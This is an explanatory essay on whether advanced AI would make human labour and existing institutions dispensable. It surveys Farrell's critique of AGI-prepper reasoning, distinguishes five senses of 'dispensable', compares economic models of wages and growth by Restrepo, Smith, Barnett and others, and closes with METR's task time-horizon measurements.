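# Would advanced AI make human labour and existing institutions dispensable?

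## The argument and what "dispensable" means

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to match or exceed human ability at nearly all work. Researchers in several disciplines ask whether human labour and existing institutions would then become dispensable. Economists have mostly asked about wages and growth. Political scientists are more interested in whether software could do what a ministry or a court does, and for whom. Philosophers have long asked what work is worth to the person who does it. The disagreements are hard to follow partly because "dispensable" can mean at least five different things, and people who agree about one meaning often disagree about the others.

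The political scientist Henry Farrell, who opposes the case for dispensability, gave one of its clearest statements in his 2025 essay *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?* The essay sets out what he took to be the reasoning of people who want governments to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all or nearly all the work people do. DOGE is the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting project in the US federal government that began in January 2025 and had Elon Musk as its public face.

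Farrell starts from a forecast by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser. They predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most of science and engineering, and would finish tasks that take people months or years, such as curing diseases or designing weapons. If that is right, Farrell reasons on the preppers' behalf, the US government does not need a large apparatus, such as the National Science Foundation, to decide which scientists to fund. By the same reasoning, if machines out-think people at most or all tasks, human expertise is useful only for telling the machines what people want. Most human institutions are then "obsolescing assets that need to be ripped out", and DOGE is only a beginning. Farrell had heard something similar from a person close to the project, who expected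 AGI by late 2026.

He rejects the whole argument he reconstructs. In Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, a later post in his newsletter, he complains of "feral thought experiments" that people use to prophesy the near future. An opponent's reconstruction can combine steps that no one has combined, so it helps to compare it with the optimists' own words.

The argument's central image is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is how Amodei sums up what he calls "powerful AI" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay about how well things could go. This system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, from a keyboard to the internet, with more skill than the most capable humans. It can work on its own on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification where necessary. It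 has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either separately or together. Amodei thought such a system could come as early as 2026, but that it could also take much longer.

Farrell's reconstruction follows Amodei closely up to this point, but then departs from him. Much of the 2024 essay is about what intelligence cannot do quickly. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and Amodei thinks that intelligence will run into similar shortages: experiments on living cells take time, some data do not exist yet, chaotic systems are hard to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. He expects very capable AI to find ways around many of these limits eventually, though not around physical laws. He writes that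 he is not suggesting "that we literally replace judges with AI systems". He is also fairly hopeful that rich countries will share the benefits of AI among their own citizens, partly because their governments have the capacity to run programmes for everybody, so his hope depends on the kind of institutions that the preppers supposedly want to rip out.

By January 2026, Amodei was also using the image as a warning. He repeated his earlier definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and Fortune (2026) reported that he now thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away and might pose the most serious national security threat in a century.

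### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument from AGI to disposable institutions needs five premises:

1. AI that can do nearly all human work is coming soon.
2. Such AI will make human labour unnecessary.
3. It will also be able to do what institutions do.
4. It will serve human ends.
5. Whatever will soon be unnecessary may be broken now.

Amodei expects human labour to stay useful in the short term, because an AI that does 90 per cent of a job makes the person who does the other 10 per cent more productive, and the remaining work can expand to employ nearly everyone. In the long run, he thinks AI will become so effective and cheap that this will no longer hold, and that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense".

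Amodei's discussion of law is probably the best case for the claim that AI would make existing institutions dispensable. Legal systems rely on vague standards such as "cruel and unusual punishment", which no one has managed to turn into mechanical rules. People have to interpret these standards, and they bring bias and whim. On Amodei's account, earlier attempts to automate this kind of judgement failed because ordinary code was not clever enough. He writes that AI is the first technology that can make broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable way. If it can do that for a court, it could probably do it for a licensing office. Amodei concludes only that AI could help judges and serve as a patient guide to public services, but a bolder reader could use the same observation to argue that the institutions themselves are dispensable.

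Amodei assumes in his hopeful essay that such systems will serve human ends. If that turns out to be false, he says, we are back to talking about risks.

Nothing in his essay supports premise 5. Farrell supplies it as what a person would have to believe to get from the forecast to the demolition. The premise has some common sense behind it. A railway that has ordered new locomotives does not pay for a full overhaul of the old ones or worry much about scratches. But it keeps running the old locomotives until the new ones arrive. It is prudent to stop maintaining something in its last months, but scrapping it early makes sense only if going without it would do little harm, or if it was doing harm itself.

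The same forecast can therefore support very different plans. An anonymous commenter on Farrell's essay at Programmable Mutter usefully distinguished three: to prepare for AGI, to stop worrying about problems such as global warming because AGI will solve them, and to destroy existing arrangements because AGI will replace them. Someone could be certain of premises 1 to 4 and still conclude only that governments should prepare.

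A delay would also affect some of the premises more than others. If AGI arrives ten years later than its supporters expect, everything they believed about its effects on labour and government might still come true. But a society that had broken its institutions because it trusted the original date would have spent those ten years with neither the old arrangements nor the new.

### What the terms mean

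The history of the term "AGI" makes its meaning hard to pin down. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, traces the term's revival to the 2010s, when companies such as OpenAI used it as shorthand for a machine intelligence that would rival human intelligence and later surpass it. The term then became part of their marketing. Amodei dislikes it, and his "powerful AI" differs somewhat from AGI as defined here. His definition is more demanding because it requires the ability of a Nobel laureate, which few jobs need, but less demanding because it doesn't require a physical body. A system could meet his definition while plumbers and care workers went on working much as before, at least until it had enough robots to direct.

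Academic usage can be looser still. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) defines a "post-AGI" economy as one in which capable and fairly autonomous AI can perform a large share of valuable cognitive work. An argument that human labour will become unnecessary requires AI that can do nearly all the work, and evidence that AI will soon be able to do a large share does not establish that.

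An institution here means a lasting set of rules and roles through which people coordinate, such as a court, an agency, a market or an election. It does not mean a building or its staff. In *AI as Social Technology*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) treat bureaucracies, markets and democracy as technologies because each lets very large numbers of strangers deal with one another. People in a village can keep track of everyone they depend on, but millions of people have to rely on simplified summaries such as prices, official categories and opinion surveys. On this view, claiming that AI could do what an institution does means claiming that it could take over the summarising and coordinating, along with everything else the institution does.

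Two more terms, compute and alignment, recur throughout the debate. Compute is the computing capacity that AI systems use when they work. Because it is finite, Amodei's copies number in the millions rather than being unlimited, and anyone who uses compute for one purpose gives up some other use of it. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the ends that its designers or users intend, whether or not those ends are good or anyone else shares them. A system could therefore follow its owner's wishes perfectly and still fail to serve human ends in any sense that the rest of the population would recognise.

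### Five senses of "dispensable"

People who call a job or an agency dispensable may have any of the following in mind.

| Sense | Meaning | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceable | Something else could perform the function | What the substitute is able to do |
| Redundant | Replaceable at a cost that makes replacement worthwhile | Prices, including the price of compute |
| Inessential to growth | Output could keep rising without any more of it | How the rest of the economy uses it while expanding |
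| Safe to remove | It could go now without serious loss | Whether a substitute already works, and what happens in bad years |
| Without worth | Nobody has reason to value it, for its results or for itself | What is valuable |

Each claim in the table can be true without the next one being true, as a few everyday cases show.

A worker is replaceable if a machine could do the job, but redundant only if the machine is also worth paying for. Push buttons could replace the lift operator in a building that the owner means to demolish in three years. But if the buttons would cost 200,000 dollars to install and three years of wages come to 120,000, the owner saves 80,000 dollars by keeping the operator. AI, too, may be capable of a job without being worth its cost. Amodei allows that even if AI did everything better than people, people would still have something to do for as long as AI stayed expensive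 at some tasks.

Redundancy does not settle the question about growth either. A court that hands its parking fines to software may find that it can manage with one judge fewer. The economy around it may still need more judges every year, because more trade brings more disputes, including many that the software handles badly. Redundancy belongs to a particular post at today's prices. What growth requires of a whole kind of work depends on what happens after everybody has made the same substitution, and by then the compute that made the software cheap may have become scarce. (The economist Pascual Restrepo built his model of an economy with AGI around this question about growth.)

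Suppose a town goes a year without a fire. Its workshops produced more than the year before with the same number of firefighters, and they could do so again, so more firefighters are inessential to growth in that town. Disbanding the brigade would still be reckless, because it provides readiness, and a lack of readiness doesn't show up in the output figures until there is a fire. Much of what governments do is similar. An office that watches for epidemics looks idle in most years, and so does a fund that insures bank deposits.

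The last gap, between being safe to remove and having no worth, is narrower. Two amateurs can call off a game of chess without serious loss to anybody, even though the game would have been worth playing. Abolishing chess altogether, however, would be a real loss to many people. The more of something somebody proposes to remove, the harder it is to claim both that it had worth and that losing it would not be serious.

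Chess raises a more basic difficulty. A thing is replaceable only with respect to some function, and somebody has to decide what that function is. A computer program can replace a chess player if her function is to find strong moves, but not if it is to compete as one person against another. Similarly, a motorcycle covers a hundred metres faster than a sprinter but cannot replace her, because spectators come to see people race.

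Hardly anyone is confused about the point of an athlete's race, but people disagree about what a judge's court is for. Someone who thinks a court exists to reach correct verdicts will regard a sufficiently accurate machine as a plausible substitute for the judge. However accurate the machine becomes, it will not be a substitute for someone who thinks a court exists so that a person answerable to the law has to hear both sides. More testing of the machine will not resolve this disagreement, because it is about the court's purpose and not the machine's performance.

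Even if its forecasts are right, the argument about AGI has a gap in its reasoning. Demonstrations of what AI can do are at most evidence that a job or an agency is replaceable. Breaking it now is justified only if it is safe to remove. Showing that requires further evidence about costs and about what happens before a substitute works, which tests of a model's abilities don't provide.

An institution can also be dispensable when no machine has replaced it. A committee that meets every month and decides nothing is safe to remove. The case for closing it rests on its record, and would be just as strong if nobody had thought of AGI. Some of what a government does may well be of this kind, and a person who wants to cut it can say so directly, without relying on a forecast about AI.

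### Valuing work for its results and for itself

Philosophers distinguish between instrumental and final value. A thing has instrumental value if it is good for what it brings about, as a dentist's drill is, and final value if it is good for its own sake, as people commonly say of friendship. A rough test is to imagine getting all of a thing's results without the thing itself. If nothing would be missing, as with the drill, its value is only instrumental.

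Keyun Ruan, of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, applies this kind of distinction to an economy with advanced AI. Ruan defines something's economic value as the difference it makes to the lasting ability of people and communities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. Profit and productivity count only as means to that, but human activity has value partly through the forms of flourishing that it "constitutes and enables", two verbs that correspond to the two kinds of value. Raising a child, for example, enables good things later on, and for many parents it is also part of their own good life.

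Ruan applies this to the harshest sense of "dispensable", which is that people lose their worth. When machines can do what people used to do for pay, the market value of human labour may fall, but it is a category error to treat lost wages as evidence of lost human worth. Care, friendship and citizenship were valuable when nobody paid for them, and would still be valuable if nobody paid for anything. Ruan also argues that a rise in total output does not by itself compensate people who have lost their security, their status or any meaningful role.

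Ruan lists routine, esteem, community, skill, interdependence and meaning as things work provides besides income, but also counts the stress, hierarchy, danger and lost time it brings. The relevant comparison is therefore between whole ways of living, with the work and without it. Ruan imagines two firms that install identical AI agents in administration, analysis and customer support. Each halves the human hours needed per unit of output and becomes more profitable. The first firm dismisses people quickly, closely monitors those who remain and passes most of the gain to shareholders. The second makes the change in stages, shares profits, shortens hours and gives its workers a say in how it redesigns their jobs. The two firms would rank about equal in ordinary accounts but not in Ruan's.

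This is a conceptual argument in a preprint, and the two firms are invented to make the difference clear. Someone who thinks that value consists in people getting what they want will not accept Ruan's definition or the ranking that follows from it. The point about wages and worth is stronger, because it depends only on the observation that people already value a great deal that no employer pays for.

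Most items on Ruan's list are still results of work, though. Routine and company can also come from a choir or a football club, and Ruan accepts that replacing work with AI would do good wherever other arrangements supplied those benefits better. Skill is harder to supply in other ways, since people keep most skills only by using them. Ruan cites the philosopher Avigail Ferdman, who regards the erosion of human capacities as a structural threat to flourishing. If she is right, a society that replaced everyone's wages could still lose capacities that work had maintained.

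Amodei is less worried about the loss of meaning, and thinks it is "very likely a mistake" to believe that a task becomes meaningless because an AI could do it better. Most people are not the best in the world at anything, and this does not seem to trouble them. He spends time playing video games and cycling up mountains, and does not mind that someone else is much better at both. He suggests that meaning comes mostly from relationships with other people. He thinks the harder problem is how people will make a living.

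Amodei's examples, however, are all pastimes, which are the easy case because nobody depends on how fast he cycles up a mountain. People value their work in large part because others depend on it. A firefighter may love her job for itself, but what she loves is saving people who need saving. If sprinklers put out every fire before it spread, she could still drill with her old colleagues, and they might enjoy it, but the drill would have become a pastime too. The final value of her work therefore depended partly on its results. Her worth as a person would be unaffected, as Ruan insists, and she could still enjoy skill and company. But she would no longer be needed, and Amodei's cycling example does little to address that loss.

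The same distinction applies to institutions. Hardly anyone values a vehicle licensing office for itself. If software issued the same licences faster and with fewer mistakes, and kept doing so in bad years, the public would have what it wanted from the office. But many voters value an election for more than its result. If a method of prediction could reliably name the winner before anybody voted, using it would save a great deal of trouble and put the same candidate in office. Ruan, however, counts people's participation in governing the systems that shape their choices as part of the good of a society, and not merely as a route to good outcomes. On that view, replacing the vote with the prediction would lose some of what makes an election worth holding.

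## Whether the economy would still need human labour

Amodei expects human work to lose most of its economic use eventually, but he does not work out what would happen to wages along the way. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, does so in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He asks how wages and growth would behave in the long run if AGI existed and compute kept expanding. He concludes that the economy would no longer need human labour to grow, but would still pay for it. His critics mostly dispute his assumptions rather than his mathematics.

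### Two assumptions and two kinds of work

Restrepo thinks of AGI as a recipe for turning compute into work. He assumes that a finite amount of compute will one day be enough to do any kind of work, and AGI, by his definition, arrives when this becomes true. For some tasks, the amount may be impractically large. If it took a whole data centre to replace one therapist, AGI in this sense would exist but therapists would keep their jobs.

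The assumption covers physical work, which computers would do by directing machinery, and work that people seem to prefer a person to do. "Compute" here means computing and energy combined. Restrepo thinks that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch, and asks whether anyone would deny sick children superhuman medical care because it lacked one. In his model, a preference for people therefore increases the compute needed to replace them but never makes automation impossible.

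Restrepo also assumes that compute, though finite at any moment, grows without limit. The world's computers could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980 and 10¹⁸ in 2007. He puts the present figure at about 10²¹, relying on an estimate from 2023, and cites another estimate that it could reach 10⁵⁴ in the long run.

He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand without limit, or become ever more valuable, if output is to grow without limit. His examples include feeding and housing people, producing energy, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed quantity while output grows, without its price rising without limit. Here he lists arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and, more surprisingly, judicial work. (He suspects that academic economics belongs on the list too.)

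The examples are only illustrations, and "supplementary" work can still be important. A country might prize its judges and yet be able to grow richer forever with the same number of them. Whether it could depends on how many disputes a richer economy produces and how people want them settled. Restrepo accepts that future preferences and problems will change which work is supplementary.

### Why wages survive and the labour share does not

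Within any single task, people and compute can replace each other at a fixed rate. If α units of compute can do what one person does, the amount of work completed is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the number of people on the task and Q is the compute devoted to it. Different tasks may still depend on one another, as a delivery depends on somebody having packed the parcel. From this starting point Restrepo derives five propositions about the long run:

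1. Compute eventually performs all bottleneck work, with or without people alongside. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.
2. Total output becomes a sum of what compute contributes and what people contribute.
3. Output grows at the same rate as compute.
4. Wages settle at or below the value of the compute that would replace the worker.
5. The share of income going to compute tends towards 100 per cent, and the labour share tends towards zero.

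Compute is eventually used in every bottleneck. Suppose, for example, that machines produced all the food and energy while only people made deliveries. As compute grew, food and energy would pile up, but a fixed number of people could make only so many deliveries. Each extra delivery would become more valuable, until it was worth using compute for deliveries too, however much they required. Only supplementary work avoids this pressure to automate, because its value does not keep rising.

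Once compute does all the bottleneck work, a person's effort has an exchange rate with a machine's. If a job takes 10 units of compute, a person who does it frees those 10 units for something else. So an economy with workers produces as much as an economy without them that has correspondingly more compute. Restrepo also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, these steps give

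Y = A × (Q + C)

where Y is total output, Q is all the compute in the economy, C is the compute that all the workers together save, and A is the output from one unit of compute. If some supplementary work stays human, the equation gains a further term for those workers' contribution, which does not grow with compute.

The most important assumption is that the contributions of people and compute are added together. Economists often describe today's economy by multiplying machines and workers instead, because machines need people to run them. Suppose output were the square root of machines times workers. Losing half the workers would then cut output by 29 per cent, however many machines each worker had. When people and compute add together, the percentage lost is smaller the more compute there is.

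A hypothetical economy of 100 workers illustrates the difference. Each worker does work that would otherwise take 10 units of compute. All the work is bottleneck work, and each unit of compute yields one unit of output.

| | Compute = 1,000 | Compute = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute saved by the workers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total output | 2,000 | 101,000 |
| Wage per worker | 10 | 10 |
| Labour share | 50% | about 1% |
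| Output lost if half the workers stop | 25% | about 0.5% |

The wage stays at 10 because an employer will not pay 11 for a job that 10 units of compute could do. If she offers 8, a rival can offer 9 and still come out ahead, since hiring the worker frees compute worth 10. Wages would reach zero only if compute had no other use, and in Restrepo's model it always has one. But the wage does not rise with output. Output has grown about fiftyfold, and nearly all the increase goes to whoever owns the compute.

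The same wage ceiling applies to people whose supplementary work no machine does. They keep that work because they do it for less than the compute would cost, so keeping it doesn't imply high pay. For everyone else, the wage depends on how much compute their most demanding task would take, which may have little to do with how hard people find it. If unblocking a drain needed more compute than drafting a contract, the plumber would earn more than the lawyer.

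The fall in the labour share could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. Eight billion brains would together perform roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸, at least 100,000 times his figure for the world's computers. The comparison is crude, since AI need not work as a brain does, but it suggests that the result depends heavily on compute continuing to expand.

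The last row of the table explains the chapter's title. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, whereas in the AGI economy "we would not be missed". He regards this as a loss in itself, because work gave people the sense that their efforts improved life for others. Like the firefighter whose town no longer has fires, his workers are no longer needed, though they still earn a wage.

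### Comparative advantage

Many economists would expect a better result. In David Ricardo's theory of trade, a country that is worse at making everything can still earn a living by specialising in what it is least bad at. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Smith (2024) applied this to people and machines. He grants that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that human jobs depend on what else the AI could be doing.

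In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute can produce 1,000 dollars of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces 200 dollars. But the same compute could produce 2,000 dollars as an electrical engineer, so using it on patients would give up 1,000 dollars. The human therefore still works as the doctor, although the AI is five times as productive at the job.

Restrepo answers that this division of labour cannot last if compute keeps growing while the number of people stays fixed. If both engineering and appointments are bottlenecks, expanding only engineering makes another hour of it worth less and an appointment worth more, until compute earns the same in either. Suppose it then earns 1,500 dollars. The human doctor, who is a fifth as productive as the AI, earns 300 dollars, which is more than before. After that, the AI sees patients too, both activities expand together,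 and more compute no longer raises the doctor's pay. Restrepo adds that in Ricardo's theory, both countries need not specialise. A large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price.

Smith and Restrepo agree that the alternative uses of compute would keep some value however much compute there was, and wages stay positive in Restrepo's model for that reason. They disagree about whether those uses would become more valuable forever. Smith thinks they could, because a society made rich by AI would keep finding things to spend its money on, and people might then earn more and more. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of compute eventually levels off.

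He also extends the model to a case in which AI does scientific research and technology keeps improving. Each unit of compute then produces more over time, and since workers earn what they add to output, his equation implies that their wages rise too. Output rises even faster, because compute grows along with technology, so the labour share again tends to zero. Pay can therefore rise steadily, as Smith hopes it will, while labour's share of income falls.

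Smith never claimed that good wages were certain. When he republished the essay two years later, he added a preface stressing that his argument needs some limit on AI that does not also apply to people. Scarce compute is such a limit because people do not run on chips, but scarce energy would constrain both. He gives the example of horses, which kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived. But they needed stables on urban land and people to look after them, and both had become more valuable in other uses.

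### Wages below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, develops the danger that horses illustrate. Matthew Barnett wrote the essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, and uses "AGI" for technology that can take a worker's place in every task, physical ones included. Deploying it widely is then like adding an enormous number of workers. He starts from a standard formula for output:

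Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Here L is labour, whether human or artificial, K is physical capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A now stands for the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to one. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker.

In the short run, a shortage of capital may hold wages down. If artificial workers multiply faster than the things they work with, each worker adds less. The world's stock of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge project. Barnett does not think this settles the matter, because AGI could also help build factories and invent better technology. Land is a deeper problem, because investors cannot pay for more of it the way they can for machines and AGIs. As labour and capital grow together on a fixed amount of land, wages fall.

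How fast the wage falls depends on how much land matters. Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, the wage halves, and doubling technology restores it. With these illustrative numbers, scarcity of land does little harm as long as people and machines keep inventing things.

Barnett expects invention to slow down eventually. Even 1 per cent annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress reaches physical limits, each new AGI lowers wages and nothing raises them again. In a purely human economy, wages would stop falling at subsistence, because workers who cannot eat die and labour becomes scarcer. With AGI, wages can fall to the cost of running an artificial worker, which may be less than the price of a person's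 food. Comparative advantage does not prevent this, because it guarantees only that people gain something from trade, not that they earn enough to live on.

Barnett puts the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and about 2 in 3 within 100 years. He calls these figures guesses, and his essay gives no calculation for them. His stronger argument is about the long run, when the economy is close to the limits of physics. For wages to crash within 20 years, land, energy or capital would have to run short much sooner, while technology was still improving, and he thinks wages could plausibly rise in that period. The 1 in 3 figure therefore deserves less weight than the reasoning about wage floors.

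Smith has a partial answer about energy. He notes that the cost of building a chip factory has tended to double every four years while energy prices have hardly changed, so something other than energy must be making compute expensive. As long as that remains true, machines cannot simply outbid people for electricity and turn it into more machines. He also expects governments to step in before people starve.

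Restrepo concedes that his reassurance about wages fails if the economy depends on other finite resources. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, wages and rents combined would still rise. "We own these other factors just as we own labor," he writes. That helps people who own land, but a tenant with only labour to sell could be ruined even as the combined total rose.

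Low wages would not necessarily mean poverty, because people can also live on investments and public transfers. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much richer this way even as their wages collapse. They have a stake in the outcome, since their company is hiring engineers to bring about full automation as soon as possible.

### Tastes, materials and the price of compute

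In *Discussion*, the comment published alongside Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are friendlier than Barnett but dispute more of the model. They first question the assumption that compute can do any work, doubting that it could replace athletes, because human struggle and achievement make sport worth watching. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* makes the same point about concerts, where employing human performers is part of what it means to put one on, even if robots can play just as well. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects workers to move into what he calls the relational sector, where the human being is part of what the customer pays for, much as earlier workers moved from farms into factories and offices.

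Restrepo's approach of assuming a higher compute requirement does not work here, because no amount of compute will satisfy a customer who wants a human violinist, even if it produces a better sound. How much this matters for wages depends on how people spend their money as they get richer. If they always spent a tenth of their income on live music by human players, musicians would earn a tenth of all income however much compute there was. Their work would meet Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck, because its price would rise without limit, but compute could never take it over. If people wanted no more than two concerts a week, however, the price would stop rising and labour's share of income could still fall towards zero.

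Thompson and colleagues point to evidence that rising incomes shift spending towards health care, education and entertainment. People do much of that work today, but customers may not always insist on this. For example, patients may accept treatment from a machine if it cures them, while concertgoers may still want human musicians.

The same authors observe that growth does not need AGI as Restrepo defines it. Compute would only have to do some set of tasks that together can make output grow without limit. Human violinists could then keep their audiences without holding back growth. Restrepo's conclusion about growth therefore needs a weaker assumption than the one he makes, and would hold even if compute could not do a good deal of human work.

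Restrepo's model also assumes that doubling labour and compute alone doubles output. This will not hold if chips need rare earth minerals and the supply runs short, because neither labour nor compute can easily make more of them. Thompson and colleagues write that AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour to recover Restrepo's results.

They also doubt the chapter's most optimistic claim, that workers as a group earn more after AGI than before. Restrepo proves it with a thought experiment. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked in the old way, they would produce as much as they did before AGI. But markets in his model already arrange production as efficiently as possible, so moving them cannot increase total output. They must therefore have been adding at least as much before the move as they produce in the zone, and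 their wages reflect what they add.

The proof compares AGI with an economy that has no automation. Today's economy already has a good deal of it, and Thompson and colleagues point out that going from partial to full automation might not benefit workers. They note that wages have fallen when automation has mostly taken over the tasks that require the most expertise. They also worry that the owners of AI might become powerful enough to stop workers from receiving the full value of what they add.

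Restrepo's claim also concerns total wages, and in his account many workers lose during the transition. If compute limits automation, it spreads gradually and total wages rise throughout, but if algorithms are the limit, each breakthrough takes effect at once and wages jump up and down. A worker whose last remaining task becomes automatable is certain to take a pay cut, because she had been earning a premium for doing something that machines could not.

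Thompson and colleagues object at most length to Restrepo's assumption that compute will keep growing. Annual improvement in processor performance slowed from 52 per cent between 1994 and 2003 to 4 per cent between 2015 and 2018. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models by the equivalent of a 22,000-fold increase in training compute, compared with about 45-fold from more efficient hardware, but algorithms also have theoretical limits. If both kinds of progress stalled, more computing power would cost proportionally more money, and much automation would be possible but never worth its price. They cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision can already do, which found that people would remain cheaper in many of them for decades, even if the cost of the systems halved every year.

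Prices have since fallen much faster than that, at least for some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* collects two estimates from September and October 2026. The first is that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The second is that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier AI agents at once, or billions if they used efficient open models. The fall in price seriously weakens the argument that desk work will stay human because machines cost too much. The count of frontier agents supports the view that human labour will still be needed, since even the upper figure is small beside a human workforce of several billion. Neither estimate covers robots, and results on a mathematics benchmark are weak evidence about the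 cost of automating a warehouse.

### Checking as the limit

Restrepo's model assumes that work done by compute is as good as work done by people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that this overlooks the main difficulty, which is that people's capacity to check the quality of AI's output becomes scarce as AI gets cheaper.

They compare two costs for each task. The cost to automate falls as compute and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost to verify depends on three things:

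cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience

A programmer learns of some mistakes within milliseconds because the code will not run, but a venture capitalist may wait years to find out whether an investment was sound, and is answerable for it throughout. Experience helps because an expert can sometimes predict an outcome early, but experienced people are expensive. If a checker with twice another's experience takes half as long but charges three times as much per hour, each check costs 50 per cent more.

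A firm can safely hand a task to AI only if the machine costs less than a worker and somebody can afford to check the result. Catalini and colleagues think chat, images and short pieces of code were the first widely used AI products because people could judge them in seconds. They expect a growing number of longer and riskier tasks to be cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

Their equations multiply human judgement by the rest of the work, whereas Restrepo's add the two. So if nobody steers and checks the agents, effective labour is zero however many are running. In reply to the title of Restrepo's paper, "We Won't Be Missed", they write that "humans will indeed be missed".

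The shortage of checkers may also get worse. People learn to judge work by doing a lot of it, often badly, in junior jobs. If firms give that work to AI, they save money now but will have nobody to promote in 15 years. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop, and cite falling employment among young workers in exposed occupations as an early sign. Senior experts also have reason to sell their knowledge as training data, which helps build their replacements. Catalini and colleagues think that AI-driven practice, similar to flight simulator training, could rebuild some of the lost experience in other professions.

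AI could make up for a shortage of human checkers, but only if the checking system makes different mistakes from the system it checks. Suppose an agent gets 10 per cent of its cases wrong and a second system catches nine in ten of those errors. Only 1 per cent of cases are then wrong and undetected. If the second system learned from similar data and misses four errors in five, 8 per cent of cases are wrong but approved. Catalini and colleagues fear the second outcome because they expect systems with the same assumptions to share blind spots. Their argument is theoretical and does not measure how much the two systems differ, though the severity of the problem must depend on this.

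Restrepo could reply that checking is also work, so if a finite amount of compute can do any work, it can also check, perhaps at a very high price. The two sides then disagree about his initial assumption, and their equations mostly restate their positions on it. Catalini and colleagues assume that nothing else can fully replace human judgement, so it ends up as the limit in their model. They also accept that the boundary moves. When somebody turns a check into a reliable measurement, as programmers do when they write an automated test, Catalini and colleagues count that check as ordinary work that a machine can take over. People are left with the work that nobody has yet learned to measure, and nothing in the model guarantees that there will always be enough of it to employ most of the population.

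People could be needed to check AI output and still be out of work, because a company that skips the checking keeps the savings while others bear much of the damage from bad output. Catalini and colleagues think competition will push firms to skip checking unless the law makes them pay for the damage. They call the result a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output soars but much of it is useless.

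### What kind of dispensability follows

Restrepo says that AGI "does not render labor redundant", but in his model labour is dispensable in two of the five senses. He assumes that it is replaceable and derives that it is inessential to growth. The other authors support the claim that labour is dispensable in different senses, each under a different condition.

| Source | What becomes of human labour | What that depends on |
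|---|---|---|
| Restrepo | Replaceable and inessential to growth, but not redundant | Compute that can do any work and grows without limit |
| Smith | Replaceable, but not redundant | A limit on AI that does not apply to people |
| Barnett | Redundant at any wage a person could live on | Scarce land and energy, with invention slowing down |
| Thompson and colleagues | Partly irreplaceable, and elsewhere perhaps slow to become redundant | Demand for things that people make, and the price of compute |
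| Catalini and colleagues | Redundant for measurable work, essential for checking | AI that cannot reliably check other AI |

None of these papers shows that human labour could safely be removed today. In Restrepo's model, losing workers would make little difference only after compute had taken over every bottleneck and then grown far beyond the amount of compute that their labour saves.

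## What AI had replaced by late 2026

Restrepo's model starts from an economy that already has AGI, so it doesn't address whether AGI is close. The evidence on that question comes from tests of what AI systems can do and from records of output and jobs since firms began using them. By late 2026, test scores had risen enormously. Payroll records pointed to a clear employment shortfall in only one group, young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and economists disagreed about the cause.

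### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks probably the best-known measure of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to a model and estimates the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

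The horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model can work. Models usually finish several times faster than people. The horizon also averages over very uneven abilities. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

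Time horizons doubled about every four months until they exceeded what the test could reliably measure. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A set of tasks cannot show where a model begins to fail if few of them are too hard for it.

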